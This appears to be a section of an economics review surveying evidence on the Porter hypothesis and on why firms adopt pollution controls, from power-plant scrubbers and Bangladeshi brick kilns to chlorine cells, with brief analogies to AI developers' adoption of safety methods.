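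Ambec and colleagues give the estimate of β₃ as 0.15, so an industry whose pollution-control spending rose by 10% would spend about 1.4% more on research. Jaffe and Palmer found little evidence of any effect on patents. They may have missed some inventions, because the patent office sorts patents by technology rather than by the inventor's industry. If General Motors invented a digital controller for fuel injectors, the patent would probably count towards electronics. Jaffe and Palmer said they were not really testing the Porter hypothesis, partly because an industry's spending on pollution control depends on both how strict the rules are and how cleverly the industry responds to them.

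Studies that count only environmental patents have been more favorable to the hypothesis. Ambec and colleagues list several that found more of these patents where regulation was stricter. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and concluded that regulation generally increases green innovation.

A firm may fund green innovation by cutting other research, so more green innovation doesn't necessarily mean more innovation overall. *Environmental regulation, green innovation, and productivity* (Jiang and Tol, 2026) found signs of this among Chinese listed firms between 2010 and 2018. Environmental policies raised compliance costs and reduced average research spending, but green innovation brought higher returns than other innovation for some heavy polluters with medium to high productivity. The weak version is therefore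 well supported for green technology, but much less so for innovation as a whole.

### American evidence on productivity

Most tests of the strong version use *total factor productivity*, which is output divided by a weighted combination of inputs such as labor and capital. Suppose a plant makes 100 units of output from 100 units of input. If a rule makes it use 5 more units of input to run a scrubber, its productivity falls by about 5%, because the measure doesn't count cleaner air as output.

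Higher productivity also doesn't guarantee higher profit. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which a tax on emissions makes firms scrap their oldest machines. The firms' remaining machines are more productive on average, but their profits fall. Higher productivity after regulation therefore doesn't show that firms would have profited from making the change voluntarily.

The largest American study, Greenstone, List and Syverson's *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2012), used nearly 1.2 million annual observations of manufacturing plants between 1972 and 1993. Areas that failed national air-quality standards faced stricter rules, and productivity at surviving polluting plants was about 2.6% lower under those rules.

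That figure probably understates the loss. Regulated plants may raise their prices, which makes them look more productive when researchers measure output in dollars. The weakest plants may also close and drop out of the data. After correcting for both effects, Greenstone and colleagues estimated a loss of 4.8%, or roughly $21 billion a year, which was about 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

Rules on carbon monoxide were an exception and seemed to raise productivity, especially at oil refineries. This fits an earlier study, *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 1998), which compared refineries around Los Angeles, where air rules were some of the strictest in the country, with refineries elsewhere. Each local rule led to about $3 million of investment per plant when it took effect and another $5 million when it became stricter. Yet between 1987 and 1992, productivity rose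 sharply at the Los Angeles refineries and fell at refineries in other regions.

Berman and Bui measured physical quantities of oil and fuel, so higher prices can't explain the result. But all of California had only 24 operating refineries, and those around Los Angeles were partly recovering from a decline earlier in the 1980s, reaching the national average by 1992.

Berman and Bui suggest that refineries elsewhere did not install the same productive equipment because uncertainty made it sensible to wait. Suppose an investment costs 10 and is equally likely to bring in 18 or 4. Investing now earns 1 on average, which is better than never investing. But a firm that can wait to learn which outcome is coming will invest only in the good case, and earns 4 on average. If a rule forces the firm to invest now and the good outcome arrives, its productivity rises and the rule appears to have helped,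 even though waiting was the better choice given what the firm knew. Some of the profitable opportunities that firms seem to have missed in these studies may be investments that happened to turn out well.

Another study of refineries suggests the opposite. *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation, and Plant-Level Productivity* uses data from 1979 to 1990 and finds that each extra dollar of pollution-control cost is associated with $1.35 of lost productivity at refineries, $1.74 at paper mills and $3.28 at steel mills. If pollution control produced nothing of value to the plant, we'd expect a loss of about $1, so these figures suggest large hidden costs. However, they compare different plants, and an old plant might be both unproductive and expensive to clean up for reasons unrelated to regulation.

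### Chinese evidence, and the benefit of cleaner air

Dirty air makes workers ill and less productive, so a rule that cleans the air can raise output without improving any firm's technology. Viard, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Air Pollution Regulation*, separated this benefit from the cost of compliance. In 2003, China imposed stricter air rules on 113 cities. A standard comparison of firms in those cities with firms elsewhere showed a 3.8% fall in productivity.

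Viard and colleagues then compared only firms within ten kilometers of each other on opposite sides of a regulated city's boundary. Air quality was similar for all these firms, but only some of them had to comply. The loss from compliance was 6.4%, which implies that cleaner air had produced an offsetting gain of 2.6%.

The American carbon monoxide result, a gain of 1.7–2.2%, might also come from healthier workers. This matters for adoption because a firm shares the benefit of cleaner air with all its neighbors, including those that do nothing to cut pollution. That benefit is therefore mostly an externality and doesn't belong in g.

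Water rules in China seem to have reduced firms' productivity far more. Officials' promotions depended partly on readings from monitoring stations, which detect pollution from upstream but not from downstream, so officials had reason to be strict with firms just upstream of a station and lenient with those just downstream. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018), an early presentation of this research, reports that productivity in polluting industries was 27% lower at upstream firms than at downstream ones. Viard and colleagues cite a 24% reduction from the 2020 paper. The presentation shows no such gap in industries that don't pollute, which makes it unlikely that upstream sites were just worse places to do business.

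The most favorable recent result comes from China's sulfur rules of 1998, which required firms in about half of the country's prefectures to control their emissions or adopt cleaner technology. Lu and Pless (2026) found in *Greening to grow* that, relative to unregulated firms, productivity rose by about 5% among regulated firms in less polluting industries and stayed about level in dirtier ones.

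Part of the gain came from weak firms closing. Suppose four firms have productivities of 80, 90, 110 and 120, for an average of 100. If the weakest closes, the average rises to about 107, although no firm has improved. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (2025), Lu and Pless's summary of their work, reports that surviving firms also bought newer machinery and used their materials more efficiently. State-owned firms made no comparable gains, perhaps because the government protected them.

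Chen, Wu and Yun (2025), in *The geography of pollution regulation and productivity*, studied the same policy and reached a much less favorable conclusion. They also found that weak firms closed, but productivity growth over ten years fell among the survivors. The survivors burned less coal, changed their products and innovated more, all of which were costly. The firms that were most productive at the start lost the most.

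The government chose to regulate areas with a record of bad air, which may have been developing differently anyway. To address this, Lu and Pless adjusted for fixed differences between prefectures and for their separate trends over time. Chen and colleagues used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that influences where regulation applies but should affect productivity in no other way, and based it on engineering considerations about emissions. If that instrument is valid, it deals with the problem more directly. Until someone reconciles the two results, the 5% gain is weak evidence that regulation led individual firms to profits they had missed.

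### Europe and the combined evidence

European data also provide little support for the strong version. Benatti, Groiss and colleagues, in *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, followed nearly three million firms in six countries from 2003 to 2019. A large tightening of environmental policy reduced productivity growth at highly polluting firms by an average of about a third over five years. For example, growth of 1.5% a year would fall to about 1%. Benatti and colleagues had to estimate most firms' emissions from company accounts, so they may have misclassified some polluters.

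Very large polluters did better, and their productivity growth turned positive three years after policy tightened. Benatti and colleagues attribute this to easier access to finance and more research experience. OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* similarly reports that only the most productive firms gain from stricter policy, while the least productive lose. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that the best Chinese firms lost the most. Deixelberger (2026), in *Environmental policies and firm productivity*, found small and often insignificant average effects in the EU between 2013 and 2022. The effects were more negative in heavily regulated industries that use a lot of inputs, and more positive in flexible, less regulated industries.

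Defenders of Porter argue that many studies stop too early, because firms pay for new equipment before they learn to use it well. A study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, which Ambec and colleagues describe, supports this argument. Productivity fell in the first year after rules became stricter, but gains by the fourth year more than made up for the loss. Benatti and colleagues still found losses after five years, though, and Chen and colleagues found them after ten, so this delay can't fully explain the losses.

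The best description of what usually happens may come from a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialized countries, also covered in Ambec and colleagues' review. It tested each step of Porter's argument. Stricter regulation led to more environmental innovation, which improved business performance. But regulation also harmed performance directly, and the gains from innovation offset only part of that harm.

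*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) gathered over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The estimates varied widely, and the most common result was no statistically significant effect. Many of the true effects could still be nonzero, because a small study can easily miss a loss of 2% or 3%.

Positive effects were more common in studies of countries and regions than in studies of firms and industries. Cohen and Tubb consider this consistent with the strong version of the hypothesis, because strict but flexible rules might raise a country's competitiveness over time. But a country can also gain when its weak firms close, and strict rules may be easier to pass where the economy is already successful. In either case, the positive effect would not show that a typical firm profits from adopting cleaner methods.

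A rule that lowers productivity can still be worthwhile. Palmer and colleagues argued that the benefits of a cleaner environment should justify the costs of environmental rules, and IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* concludes that those benefits appear to be much larger than the costs.

### Flexible and prescriptive rules

When Jaffe and Palmer wrote, almost all American environmental rules specified how to reduce pollution as well as how much, so the losses in older American studies aren't evidence against the narrow version of the hypothesis. Some of those rules were badly designed for spreading new technology. Ambec and colleagues cite a study of electric utilities in the 1970s, which found that air pollution rules led companies to keep old equipment longer, probably because the rules were stricter for new plants.

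In 1990, the United States replaced its prescriptive sulfur rules for power plants with a market in emission permits. The old rules gave a plant burning high-sulfur coal no reason to remove more than 90% of the sulfur, but under the new ones every extra ton it removed left it with a permit to sell. Plants switched to cleaner coal, experimented with blending fuels and had reason to improve their scrubbers. Compliance was much cheaper than expected, although it still cost money overall.

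Engineers and chemists had usually made the decisions about sulfur emissions, but financial executives took over once permits became assets the company could trade. This suggests that a saving is more likely to affect a firm's decision if it appears in the accounts of someone with authority to act on it.

Other results are mixed. Benatti and colleagues found that taxes and permits harmed polluters' productivity less than performance standards did, and that subsidies for green technology eventually raised productivity. Zhang and colleagues say that their results support the narrow version of the hypothesis, but they also found that prescriptive regulation drove green innovation most consistently and effectively, which seems to contradict that version. The evidence that flexible rules lower costs is stronger than the evidence that they increase innovation.

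### What a loss implies about adoption

These studies all measure what happens to firms after regulation. Rexhäuser and Rammer's work on German firms and research on brick kilns more directly address whether firms adopt a method sooner because it benefits them. The productivity results are only indirect evidence on that question. If regulation usually costs firms money, perhaps firms had already adopted everything that was profitable.

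A firm can lose money under a pollution rule whether or not it had already adopted the profitable ways to cut pollution. Suppose there are ten methods, of which three earn a firm 1 each and seven cost it 2 each. If a firm has already adopted the three profitable methods, a rule that requires all ten costs it 14. If another firm has adopted none, the same rule costs it 11. A researcher would see a loss at both firms, even though the prospect of profit had led only the first to adopt the profitable methods.

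We would learn more from a gain after regulation. If the strong version of the Porter hypothesis were always true, and the gains went to the firms that complied, then firms would routinely be leaving profitable methods unused, and a private gain would not be enough for adoption. The evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, that some firms leave some profitable methods unused.

The clearest examples come from voluntary programs. Under Green Lights, the EPA advised companies on saving electricity. Porter and van der Linde report that nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet companies made them only after joining. A Canadian program called Enviroclub gave small and medium-sized companies four days of workshops and 90 hours of a consultant's time. According to Ambec and colleagues, all of its first 187 projects cut both pollution and costs. The program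 was set up to find profitable projects, so its success rate is weak evidence about pollution control in general. But the companies hadn't carried out these projects before, and a simple estimate of savings would leave out the cost of the consultant's 90 hours.

None of this research covers AI developers, who probably miss fewer gains of this kind. They routinely test how fast and capable their models are, whereas Robbins had little reason to study its wastewater until it faced closure. But a safety method that makes a model cheaper to run may still spread slowly if it takes months of engineering to install, or if the team that would install it doesn't pay for computing.

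## Why firms adopt pollution controls: savings compared with regulation

Most tests of the Porter hypothesis combine pollution controls that save a firm fuel or materials with controls that only reduce harm to other people. Several European studies separate the two, using surveys in which firms report the new products and processes they introduced. An "innovation" in these surveys only has to be new to the firm, so a factory that buys a standard filter counts as an innovator. The results are therefore about adoption as much as invention.

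### Profits after adoption

Rexhäuser and Rammer (2011), in *Unmasking the Porter Hypothesis*, used a 2009 survey of German firms to study return on sales, which is profit as a share of sales. They sorted environmental innovations by whether each one saved energy or materials and whether regulation had prompted it. They then compared firms that had each type with firms that had none.

| Type of innovation | Prompted by regulation | Voluntary |
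|---|---|---|
| Saves energy or materials | 1.4 points higher | 0.8 points higher |
| Only reduces harm to others | 0.8 points lower | No significant difference |

A firm with sales of €100 million and a 5% return on sales earns €5 million. A gain of 1.4 percentage points would raise that to €6.4 million, and a loss of 0.8 points would cut it to €4.2 million.

The loss probably arises because the firm has to buy and run equipment that gives it nothing extra to sell. It could recover the cost through higher prices, but only if customers accept them. *The Impact of Regulation-driven Environmental Innovation on Innovation Success and Firm Performance* (Rennings and Rammer, 2011), a separate study of German firms, found that new processes introduced to comply with environmental rules lowered profit margins. Rennings and Rammer took this as a sign that firms couldn't pass the cost on. Margins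 were higher at firms whose innovations came from rules on recycling, waste or the efficient use of resources.

Firms that reduce pollution voluntarily can avoid most of the cost by choosing inexpensive projects. Suppose a factory could install three filters that cost 0.1, 1 and 3 units a year. A manager who wants good relations with the neighbors might install only the first, which would barely affect profit. A rule requiring all three would cost the factory 4.1 units a year.

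The 0.8-point loss is less certain than the gains from saving resources. The abstract of the published version, *Environmental Innovations and Firm Profitability* (Rexhäuser and Rammer, 2014), says only that innovations that don't save resources bring no positive return. *Environmental Innovation and Firm Profitability* (Axenbeck, 2019) nevertheless describes the 2014 article as finding a decrease. Both accounts support the conclusion that controls that only reduce harm don't pay for themselves.

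Ghisetti and Rennings (2014), in *Environmental innovations and profitability*, found the same pattern when they matched the innovations that German firms reported in 2009 with the firms' results in the 2011 survey. Innovations that saved energy or materials made firms more competitive, while those that only reduced environmental harm made them less competitive. In an earlier version, Ghisetti and Rennings (2013) also suggested that harm-reducing innovations might be profitable in the long run, and found that profits changed only at firms that had introduced many environmental innovations.

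Saving resources doesn't always raise profits either. Axenbeck repeated the German analysis with a 2015 survey and split the firms by size. Resource-saving innovations prompted by regulation were associated with higher profits at firms with fewer than 250 employees and less than €50 million in sales, but with lower profits at larger firms. The 2009 survey showed no such difference between smaller and larger firms. Axenbeck suggests that by 2015 most large firms had already made their most profitable improvements. If so, a method that also improved performance at the first plants to use it may not do so at the remaining plants.

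### Why profitable adopters don't prove that profit caused adoption

Firms choose the innovations that suit them, so the profits of adopters are a poor guide to what other firms would gain. For example, a system to recover waste heat might raise yearly profit by 2 at the 30 firms out of 100 that produce the most waste heat, and lower it by 1 at the other 70. If only the 30 install it, a survey of adopters will show a gain of 2 each, but a rule that made all 100 firms install it would lower average profit by 0.1.

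High profits might also lead to adoption, because a profitable firm can more easily afford new equipment. Ghisetti and Rennings reduced this problem by measuring profits two years after the innovations. But if a firm had been unusually profitable all along, its innovations would still appear to have raised its profits.

Even when a pollution control really saves money, the savings may not have influenced the firm's decision to adopt it. The firm could have redesigned a process because the law required it and discovered the savings only afterwards.

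In the German survey, Rexhäuser and Rammer found a profitability gain of 1.4 points for resource-saving innovations prompted by regulation and 0.8 points for voluntary ones. This is surprising if firms voluntarily adopt whatever saves them the most, because regulation should then push them into less profitable projects. Porter would say that firms had missed some of their best opportunities. However, regulators may have concentrated on wasteful firms, which had more to save. A survey from a single year can't distinguish between these explanations.

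### A more favorable result from Finland

Piekkola and Rahko (2024), in *The effects of environmental innovations on labor productivity*, reached a more favorable conclusion about regulation. They combined the 2004, 2006, 2008 and 2014 waves of the Finnish survey with company accounts, and found that innovations prompted by regulation raised productivity, whether they reduced pollution or saved resources. The gains seemed to take time to appear.

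To deal with selection, Piekkola and Rahko used instrumental variables. One was the share of other firms in the same region, with a similar level of technology, that had innovated because of regulation. If that share is high, the firm probably faces similar regulatory pressure, however good its managers are. The method gives the wrong answer if the other firms' innovations also help the firm in another way, for example when workers change jobs and bring useful ideas with them.

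A bigger problem is that the Finnish questionnaires recorded whether regulation was a motive only for a firm's environmental innovations as a whole. Suppose a firm insulates its furnace to save fuel and fits a filter because the law requires one. The data would show regulation as the motive for both, and savings from the insulation could make the filter look productive.

This kind of overlap seems to be common. On average, 41% of the Finnish firms reported a resource-saving innovation, 40% reported a pollution-reducing one, and 47% reported at least one. These figures imply that about 34% of firms reported both, and only about 6% reduced pollution without saving resources. Because that group is so small, the Finnish result is weak evidence that a control pays when it only reduces harm.

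The Finnish and German results could also both be correct, because productivity can rise while profit falls, and Finnish firms may respond to regulation differently from German ones. Piekkola and Rahko cite Demirel and Kesidou, who found that the wish to upgrade equipment motivated firms to adopt end-of-pipe controls as well as cleaner production. A firm that replaces an old machine to meet an emission limit may also get a more efficient one.

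### The reasons firms give

Asking firms why they adopted a control avoids part of the selection problem, because the answer concerns the decision and not its results. In *Determinants of Eco-innovations by Type of Environmental Impact* (2011), Horbach, Rammer and Rennings used the German survey to study the motives behind different kinds of environmental innovation. Cost savings were the main motive for cutting energy use. Environmental management systems, formal routines for tracking a firm's resource use and pollution, seemed especially important because they gave managers information they had lacked.

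For new products, existing regulation mattered when the benefit was less air, water or soil pollution, or less noise, but not when the product used less energy or was easier to recycle. We'd expect this if private gain drives adoption wherever it exists. The buyer of an efficient refrigerator saves on electricity, while the benefit of a quieter truck goes mostly to people who live along the road. However, firms said that the regulations they expected in future were important for all of these products, so even the energy-saving ones were not purely a response to the market.

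Frondel, Horbach and Rennings (2007), in *End-of-Pipe or Cleaner Production Measures?*, found a similar division across several OECD countries. Regulation mattered more for end-of-pipe controls, while cost savings and management systems tended to favor cleaner production. They suggested that governments could encourage cleaner production by charging more for waste and energy, which would widen the cost difference between the two.

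A charge of this kind creates a private gain where there was little before. A factory that pays nothing for river water has no financial reason to recycle it, but at €1 per cubic meter, a system that saves 100,000 cubic meters a year cuts the factory's water bill by €100,000 a year. In the threshold rule, the charge raises g, while a requirement to install the system raises r.

Stoever and Weche (2018) studied an increase in a German state's tax on water withdrawal by comparing changes at affected firms with changes elsewhere. According to Axenbeck's summary, the affected firms invested more in resource-saving processes. Stoever and Weche found no sign that the tax affected the firms' overall competitiveness. The firms adopted these processes because the tax had made them worthwhile, but the savings only made up for a cost that the tax had imposed.

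Managers' explanations for adopting pollution controls are not completely reliable. A manager may prefer to credit good planning when the real reason was an inspector's visit, and survey answers don't show how long a firm waited before acting. Plant records are better evidence of both the reason and the delay.

### Nitrogen oxides at American power plants

Popp tracked when 996 coal-fired boilers in the United States got equipment to control nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and acid rain, between 1990 and 2002. Plants had two main options. *Combustion modification* adjusts the mix of air and fuel so that burning coal produces less nitrogen oxide, and typically cuts emissions by 30–40%. *Post-combustion treatment* injects an ammonia-based chemical into the exhaust. The most effective version removes 80–90% of the nitrogen oxides but costs more.

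According to Popp, neither option benefits the plant except by reducing emissions. Both are therefore stand-alone methods, even though combustion modification is a process-integrated control.

Popp estimated each boiler's hazard of adopting a control as

h = h₀ × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀ is a baseline chance, and the x terms describe the boiler, the rules that apply to it and the state of the technology, which Popp measured by counting patents. For combustion modification, the coefficient on having a limit on emissions per unit of fuel was about 1.8. Since e^1.8 is about 6, a boiler with a 2% chance of adoption in a given year without such a limit would have a 12% chance with one.

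Regulation had an even larger effect on the adoption of post-combustion treatment, the more expensive option. Boilers in a group of northeastern states that had agreed on especially strict limits were 25 to 40 times as likely to adopt it as boilers elsewhere. By 2002, 23% of boilers in those states used it, compared with 5% in states that faced strict limits from 2004 and 2% in the rest of the country. Combustion modification spread much further, from 16% of all boilers in 1990 to 76% in 2002, as national limits became stricter.

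Better technology also helped, but far less. Each year's progress raised the chance of adopting post-combustion treatment by about 9% in Popp's simplest models and by over 20% in the fuller ones. It had almost no effect on the adoption of combustion modification, which was already the standard choice for plants that had to cut emissions.

Post-combustion treatment supports the same conclusion. Engineers developed it to meet strict rules that Japan introduced in the 1970s and Germany in the 1980s, yet no American boiler in Popp's data used it until the early 1990s. The delay was partly technical, because American engineers had to adapt the foreign designs to local conditions. But they did most of that work only after American rules became stricter, so the lack of strict rules delayed both research and adoption.

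A company's finances made no difference to whether it adopted combustion modification. Popp explains this by saying that a plant facing a legal limit can't wait for its finances to improve. Finances did matter for post-combustion treatment, a better option that richer companies could afford. A company with 10% more revenue was about 4% more likely to adopt it.

### Sulfur scrubbers

Frey (2008), in *Technology Diffusion and Environmental Regulation*, studied companies' decisions to install scrubbers, which remove up to 99% of the sulfur dioxide in a plant's exhaust. She looked at 777 existing generating units under the national permit market that began with the 1990 law. A company could comply by installing a scrubber, burning cleaner coal or buying permits. Companies had installed scrubbers on only 42 of the units by 2002.

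Many units also had to meet separate state limits. In Frey's basic model, a strict state limit made a unit about 13 times as likely to install a scrubber in a given year. About 7% of the units, or roughly 54, had a strict state limit, and 13 of them (about 24%) installed scrubbers, compared with about 4% of the other units.

Frey estimates that more than ten times as many units would have installed scrubbers if every state had set a strict limit. That estimate extrapolates a long way from a few dozen units. States also didn't set their limits at random. Ohio, for example, kept its limit lenient so that plants would continue buying the state's high-sulfur coal. Plants in strict states may therefore have differed in other ways that made scrubbers more attractive.

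Frey also tested the effect of cost, which Popp's data didn't include. She used the prices of 192 scrubbers to estimate what one would cost at each unit, per ton of sulfur dioxide removed. The quarter of units where scrubbers would be cheapest were about 2.5 times as likely to install one, but this estimate is imprecise because the data include so few scrubbers. Older units were less likely to install one because they would soon retire, leaving little time to recover the expense.

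The cost result is relevant to bundled methods, even though a scrubber doesn't make electricity cheaper, because in the threshold rule cutting the cost by 1 has the same effect on a firm's decision as adding a performance gain of 1. If companies respond to cheaper scrubbers, they should also respond to a scrubber that earns them money. But cost mattered here among units that already had to deal with their emissions in some way. Without regulation, even the cheapest scrubber would have added to a firm's expenses with no financial benefit.

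Regulation can spread a control by causing older plants to close rather than by getting them to install it. Frey cites a study of American chlorine makers in which rules worked mainly this way.

### How far this settles the question

The firm surveys and plant records suggest that savings drive much of the voluntary adoption of pollution controls and that regulation drives most of the rest. They don't show how much faster a bundled control spreads. Popp and Frey studied only stand-alone controls, so neither could compare them with a fuel-saving control at the same plants under the same rules. The surveys cover both kinds, but they record only which firms had adopted controls, not how long each firm took. Popp does point out that the incentives differ for climate change, because a plant that cuts its emissions by burning less fuel also saves money.

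Power plants are also an extreme case. Most of the plants in Popp's study served areas with little competition, so their customers could not easily switch to a cleaner plant. AI developers' customers can switch, which gives developers a reason to prevent harms that users notice, such as a chatbot's bad advice. For harms that fall on outsiders, or that nobody can see until it is too late, an AI developer is in much the same position as a power company with no emission limit. The evidence from boilers suggests that few developers would voluntarily adopt an expensive stand-alone method to prevent those harms.

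### How rules spread between countries

If stand-alone controls spread mainly through regulation, their spread depends on how regulation spreads. For *Trade, Technology, and the Environment*, Lovely and Popp (2008) collected the dates on which 45 countries first limited sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from coal-fired power plants. They note that most Chinese plants at the time had controls for soot and other particles, which China had regulated first, while only the newest plants controlled the two gases.

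Countries that began regulating after 1980 were generally much poorer at the time than the first countries were when they began. Lovely and Popp argue that the latecomers benefited from technology that the pioneers had already paid to develop. In their model, a government weighs the public's welfare against contributions from a coal lobby, which consists of mine owners, power companies and manufacturers that use electricity. New inventions abroad lower the price of pollution controls. The lobby then loses less from a rule and spends less on fighting it, so the government becomes more likely to regulate.

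Lovely and Popp found that, other things being equal, developing countries that were more open to international trade regulated earlier, which they attribute to easier access to foreign equipment. But openness also gives firms more reason to oppose controls, because firms that face foreign competition can't easily raise their prices to pay for them.

Research that makes a stand-alone method cheaper can therefore increase adoption even if no firm would choose the method voluntarily. A cheaper scrubber is still an expense for a plant with no emission limit, but it makes a law limiting emissions easier to pass.

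## Pollution controls that also raised efficiency: how fast they spread

Unlike power-plant scrubbers, some pollution controls also save fuel or electricity. These controls have spread at different speeds. Many brick makers in Bangladesh adopted a coal-saving method within months of learning it, while most American chlorine plants kept their old equipment for decades after more efficient cells went on sale.

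### Brick kilns in Bangladesh

Brick kilns produce about 17% of Bangladesh's carbon dioxide emissions and 11% of its fine-particle pollution, according to *Improving Brick Manufacturing in Bangladesh to Promote Clean Air and Better Health* by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. The government has had strict rules for traditional kilns since 1989 but enforces them loosely, so most owners have little to fear from breaking them.

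Most brick kilns in Bangladesh are now *zigzag kilns*, which draw hot air along a winding path through the stacked bricks. A well-run zigzag kiln burns less coal than older designs and makes better bricks. Their number rose from 150 in 2009 to 4,247 in 2017, according to *Impact of South Asian brick kiln emission mitigation strategies on select pollutants*, and for most of that time the government was encouraging owners to switch. But most owners built or ran their zigzag kilns incorrectly and lost much of the benefit, so the number of kilns overstates how far the cleaner method had spread.

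In *Reducing Emissions and Air Pollution From Informal Brick Kilns* (2025), Brooks, Biswas and colleagues tested whether training would lead owners to run these kilns properly. The training covered five changes, none of which needed new capital. An earlier version, *Reducing Emissions and Air Pollution from the Informal Sector* (2024), describes how each change works.

The most important change is in how workers feed the fire. Normally two or three men shovel in coal together for 10–15 minutes, then stop for 15–20. The coal piles up without enough air to burn it, and some of it turns into black smoke. Under the new method, one man feeds small amounts continuously for half an hour before a partner takes over. Workers also stack the bricks less tightly, so air can follow two or three paths through them instead of one. The remaining changes are a thicker layer of ash on top of the kiln, a double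 wall across each entrance, and sawdust in place of coal in chambers that are still too cool to burn coal completely.

The final analysis covered 276 kilns, 184 of which had been randomly assigned to receive training. About half of those 184 also received advice on rewarding workers for following the new routines, but this made no difference to adoption. The researchers counted a kiln as an adopter if it used both the new feeding method and the new stacking method. In the first season, 65.2% of the trained kilns adopted, compared with 19.6% of the rest. A year later, adoption among the trained kilns had risen to 73.8%.

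Kilns in the trained group used 10.5% less energy per kilogram of brick. This average includes owners who ignored the training, so the effect of using the method must be larger. Training raised adoption by 45.6 percentage points, so kilns that adopted the method because of the training cut their energy use by about 23% (10.5% ÷ 0.456). Boston University's *Researchers Develop Practical Solution to Reduce Emissions and Improve Air Quality* gives the same figure.

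Owners in the trained group spent 9.6% less on fuel per brick, and a larger share of their bricks were good enough to sell at the top price. J-PAL puts the average fuel saving at nearly $18,000 per kiln for the season, while the training cost about $486 per kiln. The seasonal saving is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated it from a single assessment of each kiln, which lasted about 30 hours.

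The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on fuel. The researchers estimated from energy use that emissions of carbon dioxide and fine particles each fell by 9%. This is reasonable for carbon dioxide, since burning less coal releases less of it. Smoke also depends on how completely the coal burns, so if the method makes coal burn more completely, the 9% figure understates the fall in particles. The chimney readings meant to show whether it does were too erratic to reveal a change in the average. A separate team measured particles directly and found lower levels at the adopters, but it measured only 12 kilns, which is too few to establish much.

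### What the untrained owners did

Eighteen of the 92 comparison kilns adopted the method in the first season without taking part in the training program. Their owners sent managers and workers to trained kilns to learn it, and all 18 kept using it the following year.

Their behavior also makes 19.6% a poor estimate of what owners would do if nobody offered training. According to a footnote in J-PAL's *Training brick manufacturers to reduce emissions in Bangladesh*, some comparison kilns asked for the training early and got it from the trainers or from other kilns. Without trained kilns nearby, adoption in the comparison group would probably have been lower, so the trial may understate the training's effect.

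Most owners in the comparison group didn't copy their neighbors, despite the large savings. Some may have been waiting, because the researchers had promised to train them the following year. When the training came, 28 of the 65 kilns that received it (43%) adopted, well below the 65% in the original training group. This is probably because the most interested owners had already adopted.

The method would have been profitable before the trial too, so profit alone had not been enough to get owners to adopt it. In pilot work, Brooks and colleagues found that owners didn't know the correct practices or how much they would save. Even owners who heard about the practices were reluctant because they doubted their own technical knowledge and their workers' ability to follow the new routines. The training addressed both problems by having owners from the pilot describe their results and engineers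 give support throughout the season. The trial can't show whether information without this support would have worked nearly as well.

The kiln trial also can't show how much the savings added to adoption. It measured the effect of training on adoption of a profitable method, and owners in every group could make the same savings. Measuring the effect of the savings would take a second method that cut smoke by the same amount but saved no coal.

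Trying to save money on fuel can also increase harm. Coal was expensive in 2022, and 46 of the 357 kilns originally in the study had switched entirely to firewood, which is illegal.

### Expensive kilns and unpaid workers' gains

Modern kilns cost five to ten times as much to build and run as traditional ones, and in principle they save about as much energy as the trial's adopters did. Bangladesh has only 150 of them, less than 2% of all registered kilns, despite decades of promotion. The threshold rule would predict this gap in adoption between two methods with similar gains but very different costs.

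But some of the difference in adoption comes from trust, credit and support, as well as cost. Modern kilns have often cut emissions less than their promoters promised, and buying one takes a large formal loan, which many owners can't get. The five practices, by contrast, came with training arranged by the researchers.

The method has continued to spread through organized training. By November 2025, the researchers and their partners had trained more than 1,000 of the country's 7,000-plus kilns, and they aim to reach all the traditional ones. J-PAL reports how many kilns received training, but not how many adopted the method or how many others copied it, so it's unclear whether the method would now spread without organized training.

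The kilns' workers got little from the savings. Miller, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity gains and work conditions in coercive labor markets*, interviewed 1,442 workers at 246 of the kilns and found no significant improvement in wages, conditions or coercive practices. At half of the kilns, at least one of the roughly six people interviewed met the definition of a victim of labor trafficking. Many workers owed money to the recruiters who supervised them and couldn't easily leave during the season, so owners could keep the savings.

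### Chlorine plants

Chlorine makers pass an electric current through salt water to produce chlorine, hydrogen and caustic soda. They have used three main kinds of cell. *Mercury cells* can release mercury, which is toxic and builds up in living things, and *diaphragm cells* traditionally contain asbestos. *Membrane cells* are newer and do the least environmental damage.

They also use the least energy. *Best Available Techniques (BAT) Reference Document for the Production of Chlor-alkali* (Brinkmann, Giner Santonja and colleagues, 2014) gives typical figures for European plants around 2008. The total is the fuel, in gigajoules (GJ), needed to produce the electricity and steam.

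| Cell | Electricity (kWh per tonne of chlorine) | Steam (tonnes per tonne of caustic soda) | Total energy (GJ per tonne of chlorine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 3,600 | 0 | 32.4 |
| Diaphragm | 3,000 | 2.6 | 35.1 |
| Membrane | 2,800 | 0.7 | 27.4 |

Membrane cells use about 15% less energy than mercury cells and 22% less than diaphragm cells. Most of the saving over diaphragm cells comes from steam, because a diaphragm plant has to boil off much more water to concentrate its caustic soda. Early membrane cells may have saved less. But electricity can make up as much as 70% of a plant's variable costs, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec, so a large saving should have interested managers.

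Membrane cells nevertheless spread slowly in the United States. Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003) report in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion* that membrane cells' share of chlorine capacity rose from less than 1% in 1975 to 20% in 2001. Mercury cells' share fell from 22% to 10% over the same period. The share of diaphragm cells, which use the most energy according to the European figures, fell only from 73% to 67%.

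Snyder and colleagues used a hazard model to study conversions at 51 existing plants. Only eight converted, the first in 1983 and the last in 1999. In the model, a plant with average characteristics had a 1.28% chance of converting each year. At that rate, about 28% of such plants would convert within 25 years.

Pollution rules for chlorine plants had no statistically significant effect on these conversions. Plants with mercury cells faced especially strict rules but were no more likely to convert than plants with diaphragm cells. With only eight conversions, the study could easily have missed a large effect, so it isn't strong evidence that the rules had none.

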